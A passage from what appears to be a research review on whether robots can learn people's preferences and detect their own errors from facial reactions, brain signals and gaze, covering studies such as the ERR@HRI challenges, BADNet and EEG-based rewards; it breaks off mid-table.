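*Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of comparison for robot guides. Sixty people in virtual-reality headsets followed a robot through a simulated warehouse to a destination they did not know. The robot usually took an efficient route, but sometimes it spun on the spot or set off in the wrong direction for 20 seconds. Shortly before and after each change, the simulation froze and participants rated how competent and how surprising the robot had been and how clear its intentions were, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Freezing the simulation avoids most of the memory problem, since people judge what they have just seen.

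The researchers then paid 100 outside raters to predict these answers from eight-second clips, with a bonus for every correct prediction. Some clips showed only the participant's face, which software had redrawn on a computer-generated head from the headset's measurements. Some showed only a map with the robot, its destination, nearby obstacles, other pedestrians, and where the participant was standing and looking. Others showed both. Models made predictions for the same 120 clips, and a random forest generally did best. This table shows how often each gave the exact competence rating:

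| Prediction by | Face only | Map only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside raters | 19% | 40% | 42% |
| Random forest | 33% | 52% | 52% |
| Random guessing | 21% | 21% | 20% |

Outside raters who saw only the face did no better than guessing. Redrawing the faces may be part of the reason, because the researchers acknowledge that subtle expressions could have been lost. The random forest was right more often, but its F1 score from faces was 0.19, compared with 0.18 for guessing, so much of its accuracy may have come from favouring common ratings. Its F1 scores from faces were further above guessing for surprise (0.29 against 0.19) and the clarity of the robot's intentions (0.28 against 0.21).

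Faces added little once the map was available. The random forest's F1 score for competence rose from 0.37 to 0.38, while its scores for surprise and clarity fell by 0.04 each. Seeing the face as well as the map significantly reduced the outside raters' errors only for clarity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that faces provide useful information but that the map matters more, though the evidence that faces provide useful information about competence is thin.

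The map's success doesn't show that software can infer a person's opinion from their behaviour. The map includes some of the participant's behaviour, such as where they walk and look, but it also shows the robot spinning or driving away from its destination, which nearly everyone would call incompetent. A model can therefore predict the rating from the robot's movements alone. This is useful for finding faults that everyone minds, but it wouldn't help with the vacuum owner who, unlike most people, would rather have crumbs than noise. To test whether software can detect such a preference, researchers would have to show people the same behaviour and predict who likes it, as in the Space Invaders study.

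The study's outside raters agreed with each other fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for competence, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But even with both the face and the map, they gave the participant's own rating only 42% of the time. They were often close, with an average error of about one point. Researchers who rely on outside raters usually check that the raters agree, but this check can't detect mistakes about a person that the raters share.

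F1 scores rose when the task was only to predict whether a rating was low (1 or 2). Outside raters scored 0.64 to 0.69. Models tested on people who were not in their training data averaged 0.62, compared with 0.25 on the five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can generalise well, especially when telling bad performance from good. But scores would also rise with guessing alone, from about 0.2 with five answers to 0.5 with two if the ratings were evenly spread.

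When the researchers moved to a real robot on the Yale campus, they left out faces. The robot led 45 passers-by, and something often blocked its view of their faces. A model trained on the positions of the people and the robot scored 0.61 at telling low competence ratings from the rest, with large variation between people. The researchers advise others to get body tracking working before turning to fine facial detail. This is sensible for a robot that drives ahead of someone, but a robot facing a person across a table has a much better view of the face.

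*Predicting Human Perceptions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, the journal version, reaches the same conclusions. Later work has begun using the data to improve robots as well as evaluate them. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots* (2026) aims to change the robot's behaviour when the person seems to think it is performing poorly. It leaves out the surprise ratings because surprise can be good or bad. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) observes that earlier work had mainly predicted perceived competence and had not used it to adapt a robot's navigation while it was moving.

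### Can large models read the reactions?

The classifiers in these studies learned from a few dozen to a few hundred people. Vision-language models, which take images or video along with text and answer in words, have learned from an enormous number of pictures of people. They might recognise without special training that someone is on the phone or laughing with a friend. This could help determine whom a reaction is for and what it is about.

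*Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot that approaches people so that they can throw away their trash. Its software sends videos of them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions to attend to subtle body language, particularly when the person's gaze may have shifted. The model must interpret the body language and give the time of each cue it used. The instructions also include the fact that the camera moves with the robot, because a person standing still may otherwise seem to be backing away.

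The software has one model analyze each video five separate times. This can catch an occasional error, but the analyses are less independent than five people's opinions would be. If the model tends to interpret every smile as a welcome, it will probably do so all five times. Even a plausible account of someone's body language doesn't show that they wanted the robot to come over. The researchers would need to ask them.

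*HRIBench* (2025) tests vision-language models on 1,000 questions about scenes with robots, 200 of which concern gestures, posture, pointing and gaze. Some ask whether a person is addressing the robot or another human. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mistakes on the example questions shown in the paper. Newer models may do better, but a high score would not show whether they can infer preferences from unscripted reactions. Two of the researchers acted out the cues from a script, and acted reactions were much easier to classify in the web-form study.

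No one seems to have published a test of whether a large model can predict people's own preferences from their unprompted reactions to a robot. Such a test would need a version in which the model is shown the robot but not the person. A large model can predict fairly well what most people think of a vacuum that gets stuck under the sofa, so it could describe the owner's feelings convincingly without using any information from the owner's face.

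## Can a robot tell from people's faces or brain signals that it has made a mistake?

Almost everyone who sees a robot drop a box agrees that something has gone wrong. Researchers can use this agreement to avoid much of the trouble with labels. They stage an error at a moment they choose, record how people react, and train software to distinguish those reactions from what people show while the robot works properly. Nobody has to rate the robot or earn money from its performance, and every participant can see the same error.

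Whether a robot has made a mistake is a narrower question than what a person wants, but answering it would still be useful. A programmer can add a sensor for dropped boxes, but not for mistakes nobody foresaw. People often notice those too, so a robot that recognised their reactions could stop and correct mistakes it has no sensor for.

### What the narrower question leaves out

The label "error" describes what the robot did, not what the person thought of it. People often smile when a robot fails, and they can also object to things it does correctly. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people who used it. Some of them mistook three deliberate features of its behaviour for errors, including grabbing two cups to protect against the heat.

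In the ERR@HRI challenges, teams compete to build error detectors for the same data. The first challenge, described in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024), used recordings of a robot coach leading well-being exercises at a workplace. Twenty-three employees had agreed to share their data. Two annotators marked when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting or not responding, and when the person seemed confused, distressed or uncomfortable, which they called awkwardness.

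In total, there were about 112 minutes of mistakes and 118 minutes of awkwardness, but only 39 minutes of both at once. So people looked awkward for about a third of the time the robot was making a mistake, and two thirds of the awkwardness occurred when the annotators saw no mistake. Delay explains some of this, because a person may look uncomfortable just after a mistake has ended. Doing well-being exercises with a robot at work could also be awkward even when the robot makes no mistakes.

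*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 hours of conversation with a social robot or a voice assistant. Annotators found 414 times when the system did not behave as designed. They also found 224 errors "from the user perspective", meaning that the user visibly interrupted to correct the robot.

The user's perspective is closer to a preference, since it depends on what the person expected. But an answer that someone silently dislikes doesn't count as an error, and Cao and colleagues accept that their definitions don't capture every error. The annotators also identified these errors from the same behaviour that the software analyses. A detector that did well would have learned to recognise interruptions, which are often closer to explicit feedback than to unprompted reactions.

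### Dropping the pasta

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, built a detector of robot errors that used only people's faces. Twenty-three people guided a robot arm with their hands through the movement of unpacking pasta boxes from a crate. They thought they were teaching it, but the researchers had programmed every movement in advance. The arm placed the first box correctly and dropped the second. The experimenter stayed in another room so that participants would not have an audience.

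Everyone noticed the drop, although two people showed no visible reaction. Among the 19 whose data the researchers used for training, the reaction began half a second after the error on average and lasted almost 12 seconds. Sixteen of the 17 facial action units the software measured differed significantly in strength between the reactions and the rest of the recording. The exception was brow lowering, a central part of a frown. By contrast, Hayes and colleagues noticed that people who frowned at their dancing robot typically went on to tell it that it had danced wrongly. Frowning may therefore help a robot detect mistakes in some tasks but not in others.

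Three times a second, the detector uses a small neural network to classify, from the action units, whether the face looks like a reaction to an error. A "yes" counts for up to 1, depending on the network's confidence, and a "no" counts for 0. The detector then adds up the last 11 values, which cover 3.67 seconds, and reports an error if the total reaches 6. A twitch that lasts one second can add at most 3, so it can't trigger an error report by itself.

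In tests on people whose data was not used in training, the detector caught every drop, typically about three seconds after it began, and raised 0.61 false alarms per trial. These results exclude four people. The detector missed the drop with the two participants who had shown no reaction, and it raised two false alarms per trial with two others, who had reacted even when the arm picked something up.

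The researchers then tried the detector on five new people and a new task, in which the arm sorted pipes and joints into bins. Each person saw three different errors, such as the arm putting a part in the wrong bin or failing to grasp it. The detector, trained only on dropped pasta boxes, missed four of the 15 errors (27%). It raised 0.40 false alarms per trial and took about six seconds to detect an error. Five people is a very small sample, and they worked with the same kind of arm in a similar set-up, but the test combined new people with a new task, which none of the EMPATHIC tests did.

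Every false alarm in the two studies followed a real reaction to something else the robot had done. People reacted when the arm put a part in the right place, and some were relieved that it had worked after an earlier error. Stiber and colleagues explain that their software detects large changes in a face and treats them as signs of an error. It can't tell a reaction to a good action from a reaction to a bad one. A robot that used the software's output as a negative reward would sometimes penalize a successful action that had pleased someone.

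### What happens when errors are rare

Such a detector's usefulness depends heavily on how often the robot makes mistakes. In the 15 sorting trials, which lasted about 23 minutes altogether, the detector caught 11 errors and raised about six false alarms, so roughly two in three alarms were right. But the researchers had staged an error every minute and a half. If a robot made one error an hour and people otherwise reacted in the same way, the detector would raise about 15 false alarms an hour and catch at most one error, so only around one alarm in 20 would be right. In practice, people may stop reacting to a robot's successes once they are used to it, which would reduce the false alarms, but they may also react less to its errors.

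Rare errors also make accuracy a misleading score, as the lopsided preferences did in the Space Invaders study. The organisers of each ERR@HRI challenge published a fairly standard baseline model for the teams to beat. This table compares the baselines of the first two challenges with a program that always answers "no". The last column is approximate for 2025, because it assumes errors were as common in the test data as in the data overall.

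| What the model had to detect | How common it was | Accuracy of the baseline | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach's mistakes (2024) | 17% | 71% | 83% |
| Awkwardness (2024) | 23% | 73% | 77% |
| Mistakes or awkwardness (2024) | 34% | 68% | 66% |
| Errors by design (2025) | 11% | 83% | 89% |
| Errors for the user (2025) | 3% | 97% | 97% |

Besides faces, the baselines used voices and body posture in 2024, and head position, voices and what people said in 2025. Each challenge tested its models on five people who were not in the training data, but with the same robots and tasks as in training. Spitale and colleagues describe their results as slightly above chance. This is fair for scores that give both answers equal weight, such as the average F1 score of 0.54 for the coach's mistakes, but the baseline had lower plain accuracy than using no detector.

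Cao and colleagues also ran their baselines on the conversations as if they were happening live. An alarm counted as correct if it overlapped at all with a real error, with an extra second allowed on either side. The baseline caught 40% of the errors by design and raised 163 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.24. These figures fit 34 errors caught out of 86, or nearly five false alarms for every correct one. For the user's errors, it caught 29% and raised 97 false alarms. The paper's text gives the F1 score for these as 0.29, but its table gives 0.13, which matches the counts.

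Even these scores are somewhat inflated, because the organisers adjusted the baselines after seeing their results on the test data. The competing teams could also revise their models, with up to three submissions each. Two teams beat the baselines in both parts of the 2025 challenge, but the organisers' report doesn't give their scores, so their margins may have been large or small.

### Does a detector work on a stranger?

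A robot in a hallway or a shop is often near bystanders, people who can see it but are not using it. In *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) recorded 54 people through their own webcams while they watched 46 short videos. In 40 of the videos, a person or a robot failed at something, and in the other six the task succeeded. Some viewers laughed at the failures, others looked worried, and some never reacted. The same viewer could also react quite differently to different failures.

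The researchers trained three versions of a small neural network, BADNet, to classify single images from these recordings. Each version learned a different distinction.

| What BADNet had to tell apart | F1 score, same people in training and test | Score on new people |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reactions and neutral faces | 95% | Chance |
| Faces during failures and during successes | 95% | 64% |
| Faces before and after the moment of failure | 90% | Chance |

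The high scores are probably weak evidence that the network can recognise failure. A network that has already seen a person can learn what that person looked like in a particular recording. When BADNet had to separate failures from successes, every image from one recording had the same label, so the network may have needed only to recognise how someone was sitting or how the light fell. The scores on new people avoid this problem, but they come from only four people, tested one at a time, and the best result for any of them was 86%. Bremers and colleagues suggest that a detector may need to train with each new person for a while.

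A larger test for the third ERR@HRI challenge was less encouraging. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026), in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, trained a BADNet model on 36 people from the dataset and tested whether it could tell if nine others were watching a failure or a success. Its F1 score was 0.89 for failures but only 0.11 for successes, an average of 0.50. The model had mostly learned to answer "failure", which was correct for 87% of the test recordings. A program that gave that answer at random 87% of the time would also average about 0.50.

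In both tests, the viewers in the test data watched the same set of videos as those in the training data, so BADNet could have learned how people usually react to each video. A test that also used new videos would be harder.

Parreira and colleagues also used a dataset called Bad Idea to study how people's faces react before anything has gone wrong. Twenty-nine people watched videos of humans or robots that stopped just before the outcome, then predicted whether things would end well or badly. The labels were these predictions rather than the actual outcomes, so the software had to infer the viewer's opinion, as a preference learner would. On six new people, the baseline had an AUC of 0.564, which means that if it were shown one viewer who expected a bad outcome and one who expected a good one, it would tell which was which about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each clip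 lasted only about two seconds, so the software had little information to use.

Three teams submitted models to this challenge, and each beat a baseline in at least one part, though the report again gives no scores for them. For the first time, the organisers had released the original videos instead of lists of measurements, so that teams could use modern image-recognition networks, which may find something that BADNet missed.

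Software detects robot errors much better when it can learn from the person it will be watching. In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, Liu (2025) trained models on one participant at a time. Across 26 participants, the best of them averaged 93.5% accuracy in detecting robot errors and 84.1% in distinguishing successive errors. How impressive these figures are depends on how common the errors were, but they fit the pattern in the BADNet results. They suggest that a household robot would recognize its mistakes better by learning its owner's reactions than by relying on a detector trained on strangers.

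### Asking whether something is wrong

A robot can tolerate some false alarms if it checks them before acting. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, applied this idea to a working robot arm. Its software looked for signs of possible errors in people's facial action units and in remarks that might be reactions to an error. It ignored a reaction unless the arm was moving or had moved in the past three seconds. If a reaction passed this check, the arm paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" When the person said that nothing was wrong, the detector temporarily became less sensitive to their face.

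Twenty-eight people built a bench with the arm and then had it pack objects into boxes. Half worked with the robot that asked questions. For the other half, the robot corrected an error only after someone reported it aloud. The detector had been trained on other people's faces during a different assembly task, and had no training data from packing.

The robot that asked questions dealt with all the errors that people said they had noticed, but it didn't detect all of them from faces, because people could still report errors aloud and often did. Reactions led to 38.5% of the detections during assembly and 53.8% during packing, but some of those reactions were spoken. Faces alone accounted for about 23% of detections during assembly and 46% during packing. Faces might have revealed some of the other errors too if people had waited longer before speaking up.

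The robot that asked questions also detected errors about two seconds sooner in both tasks, partly because participants reported errors aloud more quickly when it asked how things were going. One participant doubted that the robot could fix an error and had not planned to mention it, but did so when the robot asked.

Stiber and colleagues don't say how often the robot asked when nothing was wrong, but they report that people took even the unnecessary questions well because these made the robot seem attentive. People were also more satisfied with how this robot handled errors during assembly, giving it a median rating of 6.25 out of 7, compared with 5 for the other robot. These reactions may not last, because a question every few minutes is probably easier to enjoy in one session of about 50 minutes than every evening at home.

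### Forty-three errors in a hallway

The users of the coffee robot were free to walk away, look at their phones or talk to friends. In 39 visits, they experienced 43 errors, some staged and some accidental. Stiber and colleagues saw a reaction to 42 of them, or 98%. They did not test a detector, so this figure does not show how many errors software would have caught.

The coders watched recordings for reactions around errors they already knew about, and they could count many behaviours, including smiling, talking and leaning in. On average, reactions began almost 19 seconds after the error became visible, but the delay varied very widely. People in a hallway with a new robot smile and talk a lot anyway, so some of these reactions may have had other causes. To find out how many, the researchers could have coded stretches of the same length in which the robot worked properly.

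This table gives some of their counts. The two columns are not directly comparable, because one is a share of errors and the other is a share of whole visits, and each behaviour had much more time to occur during a visit than during an error.

| Behaviour | Share of errors that prompted it | Share of visits with it outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
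| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

A detector that relied on grimaces would have raised no false alarms here but missed about four in five errors. The best sign of an error was people stepping in to help the robot, which they did after 44% of the errors and never otherwise. Even this sign could mislead the robot, since some people made things worse when they tried to help.

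### From a brain signal to a reward

People can smile politely at a robot's mistake, but they have much less control over their brain activity. When people perceive an error, their brains produce a response called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can measure. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* describes how a robot could learn from this response.

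The researchers started from a public dataset in which 12 people wearing 32 electrodes had watched a real robot, some of whose actions violated their expectations. They filtered the recordings to keep slow changes in voltage, between one and 20 cycles a second. They cut out two-second pieces aligned with the feedback people had received about each action, and labelled each piece by whether the robot had made an error. They trained a neural network called EEGNet to estimate the probability that a piece contained an error-related potential. Each test used recordings from a person whose data had not been used to train it. The network was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people, but hardly better than chance for some.

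The reward is then simply

r = 1 − p.

If the network estimates a 90% probability that the person perceived an error, the robot receives a reward of 0.1. If the estimate is only 20%, the reward is 0.8. An imperfect network can still be useful. For example, if its estimates average 55% after errors and 45% after correct actions, the robot receives an average reward of 0.45 for errors and 0.55 for correct actions, so over many attempts it can still learn which are better. This works only if the network's mistakes are spread fairly evenly. More data will not help if the network consistently classifies one good movement as an error.

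The researchers tested this reward on a simulated arm that had to carry a can past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and a loaf of bread. They added it to ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm with only the ordinary rewards and penalties never succeeded, and one with a detailed reward for following a good path succeeded in 54%. Results varied widely between runs. The researchers say their method performed comparably to the detailed reward, which seems a little generous.

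But nobody was watching the simulated arm. The researchers replayed the brain recordings from the older dataset, so the 12 "subjects" in their results had reacted to a different robot doing different things. In describing their methods, the researchers don't explain how they chose which recording to replay after each of the arm's movements, and the meaning of the result depends heavily on how they chose.

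A programmed rule may have selected recordings of errors whenever the arm did something wrong. If so, the information about what was wrong came from the rule, and the brain recordings only made it noisier. The experiment would show that a robot can learn despite a realistic number of decoding mistakes, but not whether people's brains would have responded to this arm's movements. If the choice of recordings had nothing to do with the arm's movements, they contained no information about which movements were better, and the improvement must have another cause. Training an arm on shuffled recordings would help to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers compared their method only with the two other kinds of reward.

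*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis by the paper's first author, describes the same experiment with the same replayed recordings, so it is not an independent replication.

### Dislike, surprise or a broken expectation?

Even if a future experiment measured people's brains while they watched the robot that was learning, its designers would still need to know what the signal means. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* gives two answers that are easy to confuse. It describes error-related potentials as responses to perceived errors, recorded when robots "violated expected behavior". It also argues that a robot could use them to learn preferences, such as a preference for an arm to keep well clear of obstacles even if the path is longer.

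The recordings support the first answer better than the second because their labels mark whether the robot had made an error, not whether anyone disliked what it did. The simulated arm can't fill this gap. The researchers judged it against a path they had defined in advance, and nobody asked the 12 people how close to a cereal box they would like a robot arm to pass.

In research on faces, Stiber and colleagues also treat reactions as signs of a mismatch between what a person expects and what the robot does, and they found that the mismatch can be pleasant. Of the seven people who came back to the coffee robot, three reacted when it got something right that it had previously got wrong. One said "oh it worked this time", and another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up.

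An experiment could separate dislike from broken expectations by showing people a robot that does better than they expected, and another that does something they dislike but fully expect. If the signal marks broken expectations, a robot vacuum's owner who has grown used to missed crumbs may show no response when the vacuum misses them again, however much they want a clean floor. When it does clean a corner properly, the owner may be surprised, and a vacuum rewarded with 1 − p would learn to avoid cleaning that way.

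## How do methods cope with delay, distraction, differences between people and fading reactions?

A robot vacuum may already be doing something else by the time its owner looks surprised at a clean corner. Its software then has to determine which recent action the reaction was about, a problem researchers call credit assignment. They usually begin by assuming how long people take to react. According to Li and colleagues, TAMER's inventors based their assumption on research into how quickly people respond in visual search tasks.

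Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, a version of TAMER with a neural network, give each recent action a weight, the probability that the feedback was about it:

w = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = F − E to t = F − S

Here the action lasts from time S to time E, the feedback arrives at time F, and f is the assumed distribution of delays. If all delays within some window are equally likely and no others occur, w is the share of the window that the action covers.

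Suppose the vacuum spends one second turning away from some crumbs and the next second bumping along a chair leg. Its owner frowns 1.5 seconds after the turn began, which is half a second after the bumping began. The frown could be about either, and the answer depends on the window:

| Assumed delay | Weight on anything before the turn | Weight on the turn | Weight on the bumping |
|---|---|---|---|
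| 0.2 to 0.8 seconds | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 to 4 seconds | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 1 to 2 seconds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Warnell and colleagues used the window of 0.2 to 4 seconds to train a program to play Atari bowling. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the typical delay of deliberate feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The last window is invented, but it fits the Robotaxi observers, whose gestures most often began about 1.5 seconds after an event.

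Facial reactions don't seem to have one typical delay. Reactions to the dropped pasta box began after half a second on average, but Stiber and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.68 seconds. For the coffee robot's errors, the average was almost 19 seconds. A time window that suits one of these settings would miss many reactions in the other.

A better-shaped delay distribution may help a little. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) studied feedback in people's voices and used a gamma distribution, which can rise to a peak and then tail off. Researchers can also learn the window from data, as Cui and colleagues did with their automated search, but their search gave one window for everybody. There seem to be no published tests of a delay distribution learned separately for each person.

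A roughly correct window may be good enough. Arakawa and colleagues tested several methods with simulated observers whose feedback came zero, one or two steps late, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Their method learned well even though it assumed that the three delays were equally likely. Methods that treated the feedback as immediate could do worse than with no feedback. But the assumed delays covered the same range as the simulated ones, so the test doesn't show what happens when people react after the window.

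### The cost of spreading the blame

Spreading a frown over several actions also penalises innocent ones. In TAMER as Li and colleagues describe it, each action's label is its share of the feedback. With the four-second window and a frown worth −1, the turn gets −0.26 and the bumping −0.08. In Deep TAMER, both actions get the full −1, and the weight only determines how strongly each example affects the network:

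loss = w · (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

If an action only ever receives frowns, the estimate that minimises this loss is −1, however small the weights and even if the action was harmless. A trainer who also presses a button for good moves will correct this mistake, because the harmless action will sometimes receive praise. The mistake will remain if the person frowns at faults and otherwise doesn't react.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes an alternative in which the program predicts each signal from a weighted sum of its estimates for all recent actions. If hitting the chair already explains the frown, the program assigns little blame to the turn. This can work only if the vacuum sometimes turns without hitting a chair.

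People can also indicate how far back their feedback should reach. MacGlashan and colleagues used a game controller to train a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Their method applied feedback to actions from 0.2 seconds earlier, with a decaying effect on the actions before those. For an ordinary reward or punishment, the effect halved about every half second. For a special large reward, it halved only about every four minutes, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of actions at once. People who frown unprompted don't indicate how far back their reaction applies.

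Software needs time to recognise a reaction too. In the packing task with the robot arm that asked questions, Stiber and colleagues found that detecting an error took 5.4 seconds on average from people's reactions and 4.0 seconds when people reported it. The difference was not statistically significant, but either delay is long enough for a robot vacuum to make several more turns. The robot therefore has to store what it did and when, and match the reaction to the time the face changed rather than the time the software detected the change.

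### Was the frown about the robot?

All these formulas divide the feedback among the robot's own actions, so if the owner frowns at an email, the frown counts against the vacuum's last few turns.

One remedy is to estimate the probability that the frown concerns the robot and scale the feedback by it. Gaze is an obvious clue. Suppose that 30% of the owner's frowns at home are about the vacuum, and that the owner is looking at the vacuum during 80% of those and 20% of the others. (These numbers are invented.) If the owner is looking at it, the probability that the frown concerns it is

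0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63,

and if not, it is 0.10. The software could then count the frown as −0.63 or −0.10 instead of −1.

The drawback is that some genuine reactions will hardly count. People sometimes look away when a robot makes a mistake, as they did in the Hokey Pokey and coffee-robot studies, and a filter that required them to look at the robot would discard those reactions. It could also keep unrelated reactions, because people look at a moving vacuum while thinking about something else.

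The robot's recent actions can also help show whether a reaction is about the robot. The arm that asked questions, for example, ignored reactions when it hadn't moved recently. This works when the robot's mistakes are things it does, but it would miss an owner's annoyance at a robot vacuum that should have started an hour ago.

Evidence from reactions is mixed outside the laboratory, as a recent deployment in a Japanese drugstore shows. In *Breaking the 15% Barrier*, Yano, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) placed a 30-centimetre humanoid robot at the entrance for six days. A remote operator watched customers through a camera and spoke through the robot. Of the robot's 2,178 remarks, 334 (15.3%) were responses to something customers did rather than said. The researchers counted 404 such behaviours, since one remark could respond to several, including 118 approaches and 47 waves. The operator also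 spoke to people who walked past, both those who looked at the robot (17 times) and those who did not (16 times), so gaze did not decide whom the operator addressed. In another 16 cases, customers were interacting with each other.

These numbers are about starting conversations, and an operator may greet a passer-by because that person hasn't noticed the robot. Yano and colleagues counted only the behaviours that the operator responded to, so we can't tell how many smiles and frowns the operator dismissed as unrelated to the robot. They also didn't measure what customers wanted from the robot. However, their software tracks several people at once and treats interaction between customers as a separate category, which a robot would need to recognise a smile meant for a friend. Nobody seems to have tested whether filtering reactions by gaze improves what a robot learns about preferences.

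### Learning one person's face

A frown aimed at the robot can still be hard to recognise on an unfamiliar face. The easiest correction is to record someone's usual expression as a personal baseline and subtract it from later ones. Suppose the software scores lowered brows from 0 to 5. A score of 1.5 is almost normal for someone who usually scores 1.3, but a clear change for someone who usually scores 0.1.

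A personal baseline depends on how the person felt while it was recorded. If the owner has disliked the vacuum's noise from the start, the software will subtract that dislike along with the resting face. A baseline also cannot correct for someone who smiles when annoyed, because it adjusts the level of an expression, not its meaning. There seem to be no direct tests of personal baselines for reactions to robots.

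Models tuned to one person have scored much higher than models tested on strangers. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) filmed people watching 30 short videos, 20 of which showed a human or robot failure. Participants also wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin, which can follow the face when the head turns. The researchers kept data from 25 people. On people absent from training, the best model detected reactions to failure with 65.8% accuracy using the neckband and 60.6% using an ordinary camera and OpenFace. Always answering "no failure" would have been right about 58% of the time. When the researchers trained on 5% of one person's data and tested on the rest, accuracy rose to 84.7% with the neckband and 78.8% with the ordinary camera.

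This large gain may be overstated, because the 5% of frames used for training was picked at random from the same recordings as the test frames. That is about six frames per video, so most test frames probably came within a second or so of a training frame. As with BADNet, the model may have learned how someone was sitting during a particular video. Training on some of a person's videos and testing on others would show how much of the gain is real.

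Each neckband wearer spent about five minutes copying facial movements so that the software could learn to reconstruct their face, and the researchers excluded two people whose large earrings disturbed the images. This calibration teaches the software what a wearer's smile looks like from below, but it would still need examples of the wearer reacting to events of known value to learn what the smile means.

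Personal models may also go out of date quickly. Liu's personal models reached 93.5% accuracy, but Liu had shuffled each participant's data before splitting it into training and test sets. Every frame before the robot's first error counted as "no error" and every frame afterwards as "error", so a model could have scored well by detecting anything that changed during the session, such as posture. When Liu instead trained models on reactions to the first error and tested them on reactions to the second and third, accuracy fell to 74% and varied widely between people.

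### When faces become less expressive

People may react differently once they are used to a robot. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) presents two datasets that follow people's faces over a whole session. It adds up the activity of all the facial action units as a rough measure of expressiveness. The total measures how much a face is moving, but not whether the person is pleased, and talking can also raise it.

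For REACT-Nao, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot. They were asked to give it feedback with the keyboard, but were not asked to react with their faces. The robot's spaceship stayed on its own side in games 1 and 2, visited the player's side three times in each of games 3 and 4, and visited once, at the end, in games 5 and 6. Players' faces were significantly more active during every visit in games 3 and 4 than during the visits in games 5 and 6.

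This could be fading, but the robot's strategy had also changed. According to Candon, the robot also reminded players to give feedback in games 3 and 4, which may have made them more expressive. A cleaner comparison is between the first visit of game 3 and the third visit of game 4, when the robot used the same strategy. Facial activity was significantly lower in the later visit. But the first visit of game 3 was also the first time the robot had ever crossed over, so the drop may reflect players' surprise wearing off rather than a general decline in expressiveness.

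REACT-Shutter contains the sessions of the 40 people who sat for the robot photographer. Their expressiveness fell slightly over the robot's 24 actions. The trend was statistically significant, but the correlations were low, so how far a session had progressed would hardly help predict how expressive someone was. Expressiveness rose within each series of four actions before a photo, perhaps only because people were getting ready to smile for the camera.

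Other studies suggest that reactions can grow stronger instead of fading. Liu cites earlier work on the same 26 participants, in which their reactions to a robot's repeated failures in conversation grew from confusion to visible frustration, with pursed lips and impatient voices. This may be because people get used to harmless behaviour but become more annoyed when a fault keeps stopping them from getting what they want. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* notes that its participants probably expected mistakes, and that the misunderstandings had no immediate consequences for them. If this explanation is right, no single correction for fading will suit every situation.

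### A muted face isn't indifference

Suppose the owner's frown at missed crumbs scores 3 in the first week and 1 a month later, although the owner minds the crumbs as much as ever. Then the vacuum gets a new motor, and the owner's frown at the unfamiliar noise scores 3. Software that ignores fading gives too much weight to whatever is new, so it would rate the noise as three times as bad as the crumbs and leave the floor dirty to keep the house quiet.

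The robot could correct for fading by multiplying later reactions by some factor, but the owner may really have stopped caring about crumbs. Since the frown would be faint in either case, the robot could repeat an event of known value, such as the small prize from its first calibration. If the reaction to the prize has faded as much as the frown, the owner has probably become less expressive in general. This test takes up the owner's time, and it won't show whether they have become used to crumbs in particular.

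Deliberate feedback also fades. Li and colleagues note that people training a TAMER program give plenty of feedback early and very little later. They may be getting tired. Another reason, MacGlashan and colleagues suggest, is that people judge an action against what the learner usually does, so their feedback depends on the learner's current policy (its way of choosing actions).

In one experiment, people online trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without walking through certain cells. They rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable route. On average, people who had seen the dog behave badly rewarded its first step (9.8), while those who had seen it behave acceptably or well punished the same step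 (−18.3 and −10.8).

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q is the expected return if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V is the expected return if it behaves as usual from the start. If cleaning a corner is worth 10 and skipping it is worth 0, the advantages are:

| How often the vacuum cleans the corner | Advantage of cleaning it | Advantage of skipping it |
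|---|---|---|
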